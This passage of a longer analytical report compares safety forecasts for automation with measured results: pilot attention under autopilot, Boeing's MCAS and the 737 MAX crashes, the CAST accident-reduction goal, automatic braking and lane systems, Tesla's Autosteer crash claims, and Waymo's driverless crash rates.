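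Pilots thought about matters unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7 percent when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and took longer to sort out the airspeed fault. Casner and colleagues suspect that such pilots stop following what the automation does and so lose practice in doing those tasks themselves. But the same correlation would appear if some pilots were less attentive in every task.

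The experiment was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had avoided automation, and each pilot flew with a copilot who had been told not to offer advice. It therefore cannot measure how much skill pilots have lost because of automation. But it identifies the weakness more precisely than Bainbridge's general argument about fading skills. More hand-flying would not necessarily help a pilot recognize a false instrument reading. Pilots who said they practiced dealing with puzzling indications at their airline did no better on any of the faults, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar ones.

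A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers reviewed the wider evidence in *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which updated the FAA's 1996 study. The group credited automated systems with contributing significantly to safety. It also found that pilots sometimes relied on them too much and hesitated to intervene, that pilots still made mode errors, and that some were weak at recovering from stalls or taking over from the autopilot.

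The group noted that pilots often prevent accidents by correcting for faults, bad weather or unsuitable instructions, and that the aviation system depends on this. Yet safety records mostly describe events in which something went wrong. An engineer who uses accident reports to estimate how many crashes automation will prevent therefore sees the pilots' mistakes but hardly any of the accidents they prevented. The estimate will be too high if the automation cannot prevent those accidents too.

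The group found that pilots usually handled equipment failures well, but it was concerned about failures for which crews had no procedure or only one that did not quite fit.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted farther forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines made the controls feel too light. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to make the MAX handle like the 737s that pilots already knew. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

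Boeing also had to forecast what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed pilots would notice the resulting movement and counter it within about four seconds, as they would with a familiar fault in the motor that moves the tail.

This assumption determined how reliable MCAS had to be. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" failure no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it classed a false activation in normal flight as major and let MCAS rely on one angle sensor, although the aircraft had two. This therefore relaxed the reliability requirement by a factor of up to 10,000.

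The evidence that pilots would respond quickly was weak. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested false activation in a simulator without the sensor fault that would cause it. That fault also produced a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts, which competed for the pilots' attention. A congressional investigation found that one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. By 2014, Casner and colleagues' experiment had also shown how long experienced pilots could struggle with false readings, although the fault was different.

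On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

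Boeing and the FAA then issued instructions for handling the fault. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the design. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated, said the analysts had assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

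On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated when it should not have on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the tail motor, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand-operated wheel. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down, and all 157 people aboard died. The crew had made other mistakes, including leaving the engines at high power, but safety forecasters have to allow for mistakes people are likely to make in an emergency.

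One of the three crews that faced the fault landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the only crew to face the fault after the instructions came out crashed, which would be a 1-in-100 event if the FAA's assumption were right. Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, could activate only once for each high-angle event, and could no longer push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, which Boeing had resisted.

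### The goal of 80 percent fewer fatal accidents

American airlines as a whole became much safer over the same period. In 1996 two crashes killed 340 people, and the next year a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studied past accidents and agreed on dozens of changes to equipment, training and procedures.

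In *Aviation Safety* (2000), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, expected the program to reduce fatal accidents. The problems it addressed accounted for more than three-quarters of fatal airline accidents from 1988 to 1997. If the share was close to 75 percent, even solving those problems completely could not by itself have cut fatal accidents by 80 percent. GAO expected other FAA programs to contribute.

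The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later reported that the risk of dying on a US airline flight had fallen by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and gave some of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the goal, although the two are close. The goal was for the rate of fatal accidents, in which a crash that kills one person counts as much as one that kills everybody. CAST's measure of risk gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of the people aboard. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), for example, counts 65 accidents as the equivalent of 13.9 full planeloads. The fatal accident rate improved less than CAST's measure, falling by about 65 percent in ten years, the New York Times reported in October 2007.

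Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean, because the commission set the goal after an unusually bad year. But luck cannot explain an improvement that lasted so long. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent over 20 years.

CAST's 83 percent figure does not separate the effect of automated warnings from that of other changes, but the accident record gives a rough upper limit for the most important new warning. Terrain warnings based on stored maps became compulsory on US airliners in 2005. From 1994 to 1996, accidents on US airlines killed nearly 800 people, 159 of them in a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. If a better terrain warning had prevented that crash and nothing else had changed, deaths would have been about 20 percent lower. Such warnings could therefore explain perhaps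 a quarter of the improvement, although one large crash is a poor basis for an estimate. Collision warnings were already compulsory before 1994, so they cannot account for much of the later improvement.

The terrain warning seems to have worked well. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no jet with a working system of this kind had ever flown into terrain by mistake. Jets without one made up less than 10 percent of the world fleet but had accounted for all ten such crashes in the previous four years. That record ended in July 2010, when an Airblue captain ignored repeated warnings and flew an Airbus A321 into hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people.

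The CAST program had several advantages over Boeing's forecast for MCAS. It started from known causes of accidents, and many of its measures had already been tried elsewhere. It also collected data on incidents, which could reveal a new danger or a measure that worked less well than expected before people died. AVweb reports that CAST later expanded this work as part of a plan to halve the remaining risk by 2025. Boeing had no comparable record of how airline crews responded to false MCAS activations until the first accident.

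A program of many measures can also be easier to forecast because errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of 25 equally important measures typically misses its forecast by half, some doing better than expected and others worse. If those errors are unrelated, the total will typically miss by only a tenth, because the error shrinks by a factor of five, the square root of 25. A bias shared by all the forecasts doesn't cancel out, so if every team overestimates its own device, the total will be overestimated too.

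The 80 percent figure was also a goal, and people could add new measures if the first ones fell short, so meeting it would not prove that anyone had predicted the effects accurately. Later federal limits left room for a rare disaster and were not estimates of a typical year. DOT's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2019) lists annual limits that fell from 6.7 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million people on board, while the four available results ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. US airlines carried roughly 900 million people a year, so a single crash that killed 60 would have used up nearly the whole allowance.

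## Driver assistance since 2008: emergency systems and partial automation

Modern cars offer two sorts of driver assistance. Emergency systems act only when a crash looks likely. Forward collision warning sounds an alarm, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes, lane departure warning alerts a driver who is drifting, and lane keeping assistance briefly steers the car back. Partial driving automation, while it is on, continuously steers, holds a speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The emergency systems resemble the terrain warnings that served airlines well. Partial automation gives drivers the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

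### Upper limits and predictions

In 2008 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated how many American crashes five new technologies might address. The institute listed the kinds of crash each technology should prevent and counted such crashes from 2002 to 2006, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Forward collision warning systems show greatest potential* (2008). *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), a bulletin from the institute's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), gives the total as 3,435,000 a year. In 2011 Jessica Jermakian, also at IIHS, repeated the exercise with four technologies and left out crashes beyond the systems' known limits, which reduced the total to nearly 1.9 million.

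Both figures are counts of target harm, not predictions. They would come true only if every car had every system and no system ever failed. The public did not always hear them presented that way. ABC News' *New Technology Successful in Reducing Severity of Car Crashes* correctly reported that the technology could prevent or soften "as many as 32 percent" of the 5.8 million crashes a year, but its headline claimed a success that nobody had yet measured.

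The AAA Foundation's *Potential Reductions in Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* shows how much the known limits matter. It started with every American crash of the relevant type in 2016, then excluded crashes that happened in rain, snow or fog or on slippery roads, those that followed a loss of control, and those in which a driver was asleep, ill or impaired.

| Crashes in 2016 | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
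| Rear-end, pedestrian and cyclist crashes | 2,484,000 | 6,933 |
| Of these, within reach of warnings and AEB | 1,994,000 | 4,738 |
| Unintentional lane departures | 1,395,000 | 15,445 |
| Of these, within reach of lane systems | 519,000 | 4,654 |

Most of the crashes that braking systems target remain in the count, but 63 percent of the crashes and 70 percent of the deaths that lane systems target drop out. The remaining numbers are still upper limits, and the foundation did not estimate how many of these crashes the systems would actually prevent.

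In April 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new cars and light trucks, and forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Twenty carmakers had already promised in 2016 to fit AEB, and by late 2023 they had it on at least 95 percent of their vehicles, as Shepardson (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*. The forecast gains would therefore come mostly from better AEB rather than wider use of it. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark as well as by day.

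Nobody can check that forecast yet, and the rule may change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. The lawsuit is on hold, and the September 2029 deadline stands unless the government adopts the change. According to another law firm, Sidley, NHTSA also plans to revise the rule's testing requirements. If the tests become easier, the 2024 forecast will no longer describe the rule in force.

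### What automatic braking has done

The best evidence on actual effects comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool their records. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with 21.2 million police crash reports from 16 states. The first results came out in January 2025. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) followed in November and broke the results down by severity. The table shows the reduction in the crashes each system is meant to prevent, with 95 percent ranges.

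| System | All target crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB (hitting the vehicle ahead) | 49% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55% (54 to 57) | 42% (36 to 47) |
| Pedestrian AEB (hitting a pedestrian or cyclist) | 8.5% (4 to 13), injury crashes only | 8% (2 to 13) | 10% (2 to 18) |
| Lane departure warning alone (running off the road) | 2% (−0.5 to 5) | 5% (−0.7 to 9) | Not significant |
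| Warning and lane keeping | 5% (3 to 7) | 9% (5 to 13) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4% (1 to 7) | 11% (5 to 16) | 12% (1 to 21) |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes it targets, and newer systems work better than older ones. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* puts the reduction at 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. The third brake light, by contrast, lost most of its effect as it became common.

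PARTS used induced exposure, with crashes in which the car was hit from behind as the comparison. If AEB made cars stop so abruptly that others ran into them 10 percent more often, a true reduction of 44 percent would look like 49 percent. The partnership has also calculated the reduction using each vehicle's actual mileage, which avoids this problem. NHTSA's overview of the work, *PARTS*, gives a reduction of 50 percent using mileage and 48 percent using induced exposure. Extra crashes from behind are therefore unlikely to have inflated the estimate much.

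NHTSA's 1996 working group forecast that a rear-end warning, which leaves the braking to the driver, would prevent 791,000 of 1.66 million crashes, or 48 percent. An IIHS study that the AAA Foundation cites found a reduction of only 27 percent for warnings alone, so the forecast was nearly twice too high. Cars achieved the forecast reduction only once they also braked automatically. The study found a 50 percent reduction for warnings combined with AEB, close to the 49 percent for AEB.

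AEB prevents a much smaller share of deaths than of crashes. In the foundation's count, rear-end collisions make up 85 percent of the crashes AEB could prevent but only 21 percent of the deaths. Pedestrians and cyclists account for 74 percent of the deaths, and AEB does little to prevent those. Applying PARTS's 42 percent to the rear-end deaths and its 10 percent to the pedestrian and cyclist deaths gives about 765 lives saved a year if every vehicle had the systems, a sixth of the foundation's upper limit of 4,738. This estimate is rough and probably a little low, because the foundation left out crashes in bad weather, some of which AEB also prevents.

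Pedestrian braking has fallen short of what people expected. In 2017 the Department of Transportation forecast "up to 24 percent" fewer fatal crashes with pedestrians. The top of PARTS's range is an 18 percent reduction in serious and fatal crashes, though that range includes cyclists and crashes that people survived. Early HLDI data had shown 35 percent fewer injury claims from pedestrians for Subarus with EyeSight, but that was one maker's equipment, and Subaru may have had a better system than most. Darkness probably explains part of the shortfall. Most American pedestrian deaths happen at night, and IIHS reported in 2022 that pedestrian braking made no difference on unlit roads. PARTS found no significant variation with light, but it had too few of these crashes to detect a difference unless it was large.

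The November report also found smaller reductions from AEB for older drivers, in bad weather and in full-size pickups. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, looked for conditions in which cars with a system had more of the crashes it is meant to prevent than their numbers would suggest. It found such an excess for AEB in crashes with older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads, and for pedestrian braking in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. An excess can help engineers find where a system may be weak, but it does not measure how much the system helps there.

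A University of Michigan study of General Motors vehicles is consistent with the main results. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer injury crashes with automatic emergency braking and 14 percent fewer with lane keeping.

### Why lane systems have done so little

In theory, lane systems could save more lives than systems that prevent rear-end collisions, because running off the road kills far more people than hitting the car ahead. MotorwayAmerica's *Crash avoidance features reduce crashes, study concludes* reported early insurance data in which lane departure warning "appears to hurt, rather than help." By 2017, IIHS had found the opposite in police records. It calculated that the warning would have prevented 85,000 crashes in 2015 if every passenger vehicle had had it, according to Carrier Management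 (2017).

This was a projection from a measured effect, unlike the counts of 2008 and 2011. IIHS had found 11 percent fewer relevant crashes with the warning. The reduction in fatal crashes was 86 percent, but that figure was based on only 40 crashes and did not account for differences between drivers. Jessica Cicchino, then IIHS's vice president for research, thought the fatal figure was probably too high but said the technology could prevent thousands of deaths. PARTS estimates that the warning alone reduces relevant crashes by 2 percent, and the true effect could be zero. PARTS looked only at cars that ran off the road by themselves, whereas IIHS also counted sideswipes and head-on crashes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the 2017 expectations look too high for a device that only warns.

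One reason is that drivers turn lane systems off. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites research in which only about half of drivers kept lane keeping on, even in cars that remember the setting. In the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, drivers had to switch it on again for every trip. Most people leave AEB on because it does nothing noticeable on an ordinary drive. PARTS records what equipment a car left the factory with but not whether it was on, so its percentages describe the systems as people use them.

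Lane systems also cannot prevent many of the crashes. A car that has lost its grip on ice will leave the road no matter what its lane camera detects. By the AAA Foundation's count, lane systems could address 37 percent of unintentional lane departures. If that share also holds for the crashes PARTS studied, and half of drivers have lane keeping on, an overall reduction of 5 percent would mean that a system that is switched on prevents 5 ÷ (0.37 × 0.5), or about 27 percent, of the crashes it can address. That is a respectable effect, though still well below that of AEB.

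*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024), an NHTSA study, gives some support to this reading. It covered only fatal crashes in which a single vehicle drove off the road, and excluded vehicles that had lost traction. Models with lane keeping had 24 percent fewer of these crashes, but the range is 2 to 42 percent, and Scharber warns that AEB or blind spot warnings on the same vehicles may have contributed to the reduction.

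PARTS also used being hit from behind as the comparison crash for every system. That happens mostly in traffic, whereas cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads. If people who buy lane keeping do a larger or smaller share of their driving in cities than other drivers, the comparison will be off by an unknown amount. An error of a few percentage points could erase or double a result of 5 percent, though it would hardly matter to one of 49 percent.

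The low number is the relevant one for a safety forecast, because a system loses half its benefit if half its users find it irritating and switch it off, however well it steers.

### The 40 percent claim for Autosteer

The safety forecast for partial driving automation has been more prominent than that for any emergency system, and it began with a figure from the US regulator, NHTSA. Tesla's version is called Autopilot, and in October 2015 the company added Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when the car hit a truck crossing the highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles to 0.8. Tesla later cited this as a government finding that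 Autopilot reduced crashes.

Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, went to court to get the data and published a reanalysis in February 2019. Of the 43,781 cars in NHTSA's calculation, only 5,714 had complete mileage for before and after the installation. For many of the rest, NHTSA had counted the earlier crashes even though some or all of the earlier miles were missing.

In a hypothetical example, 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer is installed and 10,000 miles after, and the group has one crash in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles both times. If the earlier mileage of half the cars is missing but the crash is still counted, the calculated earlier rate becomes one crash in half a million miles, or two per million. Autosteer then appears to have halved the crash rate, even though it had no effect.

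Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed. This is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars were only 13 percent of the total and may have been unusual, and the records show when Tesla installed Autosteer, not when drivers used it. The reanalysis does show that the 40 percent figure had no sound basis. NHTSA had already said in 2018, more than a year after the figure began circulating, that it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was.

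### Tesla's own figures and the investigations

Tesla also publishes its own crash rates. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, or 84 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people use Autopilot mainly on freeways, which are safer to begin with.

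Figures in Cicchino allow a rough estimate of that effect. In 2021 interstate highways carried 26 percent of American traffic but had 10 percent of the crashes, so the crash risk per mile was less than a third of that on other roads. Suppose drivers do 90 percent of their Autopilot miles on interstates and 20 percent of their other miles. The crash rate per mile would then be 55 percent lower with Autopilot even if Autopilot had no effect on safety. In a 2024 paper, Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap between the crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

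Road type alone cannot explain the 84 percent gap, because the gap would be only 68 percent even if every Autopilot mile were on an interstate and no other mile were. Some of the remainder could be a real benefit, but it could also come from drivers choosing when to use the system. Cicchino notes that they engage partial automation less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Tesla's comparison with the average American car is also flawed because it compares Tesla crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint with all crashes that police recorded.

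NHTSA opened a new investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately began examining whether the recall had worked. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that also handles city streets. It had 58 reports of these cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws.

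A California judge found in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla stopped using it in its advertising there early in 2026.

These cases show that people misuse the systems and sometimes die. We can't calculate a crash rate from them, because there is no matching count of miles driven without incident. Better data may exist, because NHTSA now lists Tesla among the carmakers that have contributed to PARTS, though Tesla was not one of the nine behind the 2025 results. But PARTS doesn't identify individual carmakers in what it publishes, so the public is unlikely to get a Tesla figure from it.

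### BMW and Nissan

The fairest comparison so far is between cars with partial automation and similar cars with only the emergency systems. HLDI was the first to make it, using insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. The result was the same for BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. But many insurance claims come from minor collisions in parking lots, where nobody uses partial automation, and these could hide a benefit on the highway.

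Cicchino therefore used police records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022 and counted only the crashes partial automation might prevent, on the freeways and other limited-access roads where people use it. Nissan Rogues with AEB had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without it, and those that also had ProPILOT had 62 percent fewer. Partial automation thus appeared at first to reduce the crash rate by about a quarter compared with AEB alone.

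Cicchino then repeated the analysis for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The table compares Rogues with ProPILOT to Rogues with only the matching emergency system.

| Crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% fewer (range 0 to 45) | 43% fewer (range 20 to 59) |
| Lane departure | 25% fewer (range 0 to 44) | 31% fewer (range 7 to 49) |

ProPILOT should make almost no difference on slow roads, because drivers seldom switch such systems on there, and below 37 mph this one keeps the car centered only if there is another vehicle to follow. Yet the gap on slow roads was at least as large as on the freeway. Something else about these cars or their owners must have produced it, and could have produced the freeway gap too.

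Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer paid for a better package, and IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing material that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. The gap in lane departures was widest in the dark, which fits this explanation. Headlights are a weaker explanation for the rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has its own lights. The people who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have been more careful drivers.

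The slow-road check is persuasive, but Cicchino had each group's total mileage and could not split it by type of road. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on freeways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads for that reason alone, and the study would have understated the system's benefit on freeways. The check therefore removes the evidence for a benefit but does not prove that there was none.

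BMWs with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer, had 25 percent fewer property damage claims, against 13 percent for those with AEB alone. The difference may not be due to adaptive cruise control, because BMW also gave these cars a better AEB system, with a camera as well as radar. Cicchino therefore dropped BMW's rear-end crashes from the analysis. For lane departures, partial automation was associated with 11 percent fewer crashes than lane keeping alone, but the range was from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more.

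The ranges are wide because the cars with partial automation had few of these crashes. Drivers also leave the systems off most of the time, which would reduce any overall benefit. In one trial, Volvo drivers used partial automation for 8 to 20 percent of their freeway miles, depending on the version. Among owners of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, 28 percent never used it. If a system halves the crash risk while it is on, and people use it for 20 percent of their freeway miles, freeway crashes fall by 10 percent, a drop too small to detect in either the Nissan or the BMW data.

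Even a perfect system of this kind could prevent only a small share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. With the system on half the time, it could prevent at most 3 percent of crashes, and AEB already prevents a good part of those. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". His view is a reasonable default on this evidence, at least for the early designs in these studies, which Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

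### Speed, attention and extra miles

Unlike power windows, partial automation can tempt drivers to look at their phones. It meets all the conditions under which people tend to take more risks when given a safety margin: drivers know it is there, feel it working and have something else they would rather do.

The evidence on speed comes from a 2021 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lent 40 people in the Boston area a car with adaptive cruise control, and in some cases lane centering, and recorded how they drove for about a month. On freeways, the drivers were 24 percent more likely to exceed the speed limit with the systems on. Some of this is convenience, since drivers can set the speed once, a little above the limit, and leave it there. Drivers may also have switched the systems on when the road was clear and they would have driven fast anyway.

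Other changes favor safety. Adaptive cruise control leads people to follow at a greater distance, tailgate less and change lanes less often. In a field study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in comparable manual driving. Drivers may therefore go slightly faster but keep a longer gap, and nobody has shown which matters more for crashes.

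The findings on attention are more consistent. In several studies that Cicchino reviews, drivers did other things more often with partial automation than without it, and looked away from the road more often and for longer. This seems to get worse as drivers get used to the system, which a test drive or launch event would not show. In another experiment by IIHS and MIT, drivers who had used a Volvo system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as picking up a phone, as they had been at the start.

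Risk compensation explains only some of this inattention. A driver who decides it is now safe to answer a message is trading safety for something else, but one whose mind wanders after half an hour of uneventful driving has made no such decision and does not realize how little of the road ahead has registered. Better information about the system's limits might change the first driver's mind, while the second needs an alarm when their attention drifts. Cameras that track the driver's eyes can trigger one, and IIHS rates carmakers on such safeguards. It does not yet have crash data showing that a good rating means fewer crashes.

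Winston and colleagues had suggested that drivers might offset the benefit of collision-avoidance systems, but most do not seem to have done so with AEB. PARTS counts actual crashes, so its results already include the effect of any extra risk drivers took. If many had followed more closely or paid less attention, the rear-end crash rate would not have fallen by half. Drivers have little opportunity to exploit AEB because it brakes late and harshly, and few would set out expecting to rely on it.

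Partial automation may also lead people to drive more. In a University of California, Davis survey, owners of electric cars with the feature drove several thousand miles a year more than comparable owners without it. The feature may not have caused all the extra driving, because long-distance commuters have the most reason to buy such a car. Crash rates per mile don't account for any increase in driving. Someone who goes from 12,000 to 14,000 miles a year needs a 14 percent lower crash rate per mile to have the same number of crashes, or a smaller reduction if the extra miles are on freeways.

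## First measured results for AI systems: driverless taxis and cancer screening

A driverless taxi has no driver to lose concentration, unlike a car with partial driving automation. In breast screening, AI can take over part of the reading that two radiologists would otherwise share. Both technologies have now served enough ordinary passengers and patients for researchers to compare the results with the forecasts.

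### The 94 percent claim

The best-known safety forecast for driverless cars is that they could prevent nearly all crashes, based on the claim that human error causes 94 percent of them. Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, cited the figure in 2017 when she introduced the government's guidance on automated driving. Streetsblog (2020) criticized officials and organizations for repeating it.

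The figure comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes that NHTSA investigated at the scene between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, investigators normally chose one "critical reason," the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings, such as a slick road, in 2 percent. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash."

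Suppose a driver with worn tires takes a badly drained bend a little too fast and slides off the road. The last failure is the driver's choice of speed, so the crash counts toward the 94 percent, although new tires or a better drain might also have prevented it. Investigators also probably missed some vehicle faults, because they checked only what was visible from outside.

Even if drivers had caused 94 percent of crashes, that figure would cover only the crashes automation is meant to prevent. Anyone who forecasts that automation will eliminate nearly all of them is also assuming that the machine will never make the mistakes drivers make or introduce new ones.

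### How IIHS arrived at one third

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same survey to see which mistakes a machine would avoid. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), it assumed that every vehicle would drive itself, and that these vehicles would see better than people and never be drunk, ill or asleep, but would otherwise take the same risks as human drivers.

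In about a third of crashes, the driver's only errors were in seeing or noticing (23 percent) or the driver was incapacitated (10 percent). The remaining crashes involved errors such as misjudging a gap, driving too fast or swerving badly, or were unavoidable, for example because an axle broke.

The one-third figure was more a warning about design than a forecast. Speeding, illegal maneuvers and other bad decisions contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes, and a car that always drove cautiously could avoid many of those too. Adding those crashes would raise the total to at most about 73 percent, because some of the drivers may also have been incapacitated. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said designers would have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences. The study also assumed perfect sensors and no malfunctions, so even one third is optimistic for a car that drives like a person.

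### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, has by far the longest public record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
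|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The counts include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The reduction was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 88 compared with an expected 169, probably because a Waymo can do little about a driver behind it who isn't looking.

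The human figures come from police records and estimates of how much people drive. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent.

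Other differences could still make the taxis look safer than they are. They often drive with nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by as much. The taxis are also newer than most cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars of recent model years. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims, against 92 percent fewer when the comparison included cars of all ages. Waymo has not been able to adjust for the time of day.

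### Independent checks

IIHS made its own comparison from crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Driverless companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while people often don't report serious damage. The researchers therefore read each report and kept only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22 percent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation on.

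IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The first figure counts 64 Waymo crashes that the researchers judged people would report. If they had wrongly excluded another 64, the reduction would still be 36 percent.

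The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than people's. Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because IIHS counted crashes without injuries. Some of the gap may also come from Waymo's weighting by district, which probably raises the human crash rate there.

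The studies' injury results across all cities agree closely. In response to the IIHS study, Waymo cited its own earlier finding of 79 percent fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A still earlier study by Waymo researchers, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 percent fewer over 7.1 million miles. The methods changed somewhat, but the reduction stayed at about 80 percent while the distance grew almost fortyfold. Unlike the third brake light's effect, this one has not faded so far, but Waymo's taxis are still rare among other cars, and IIHS depended on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage.

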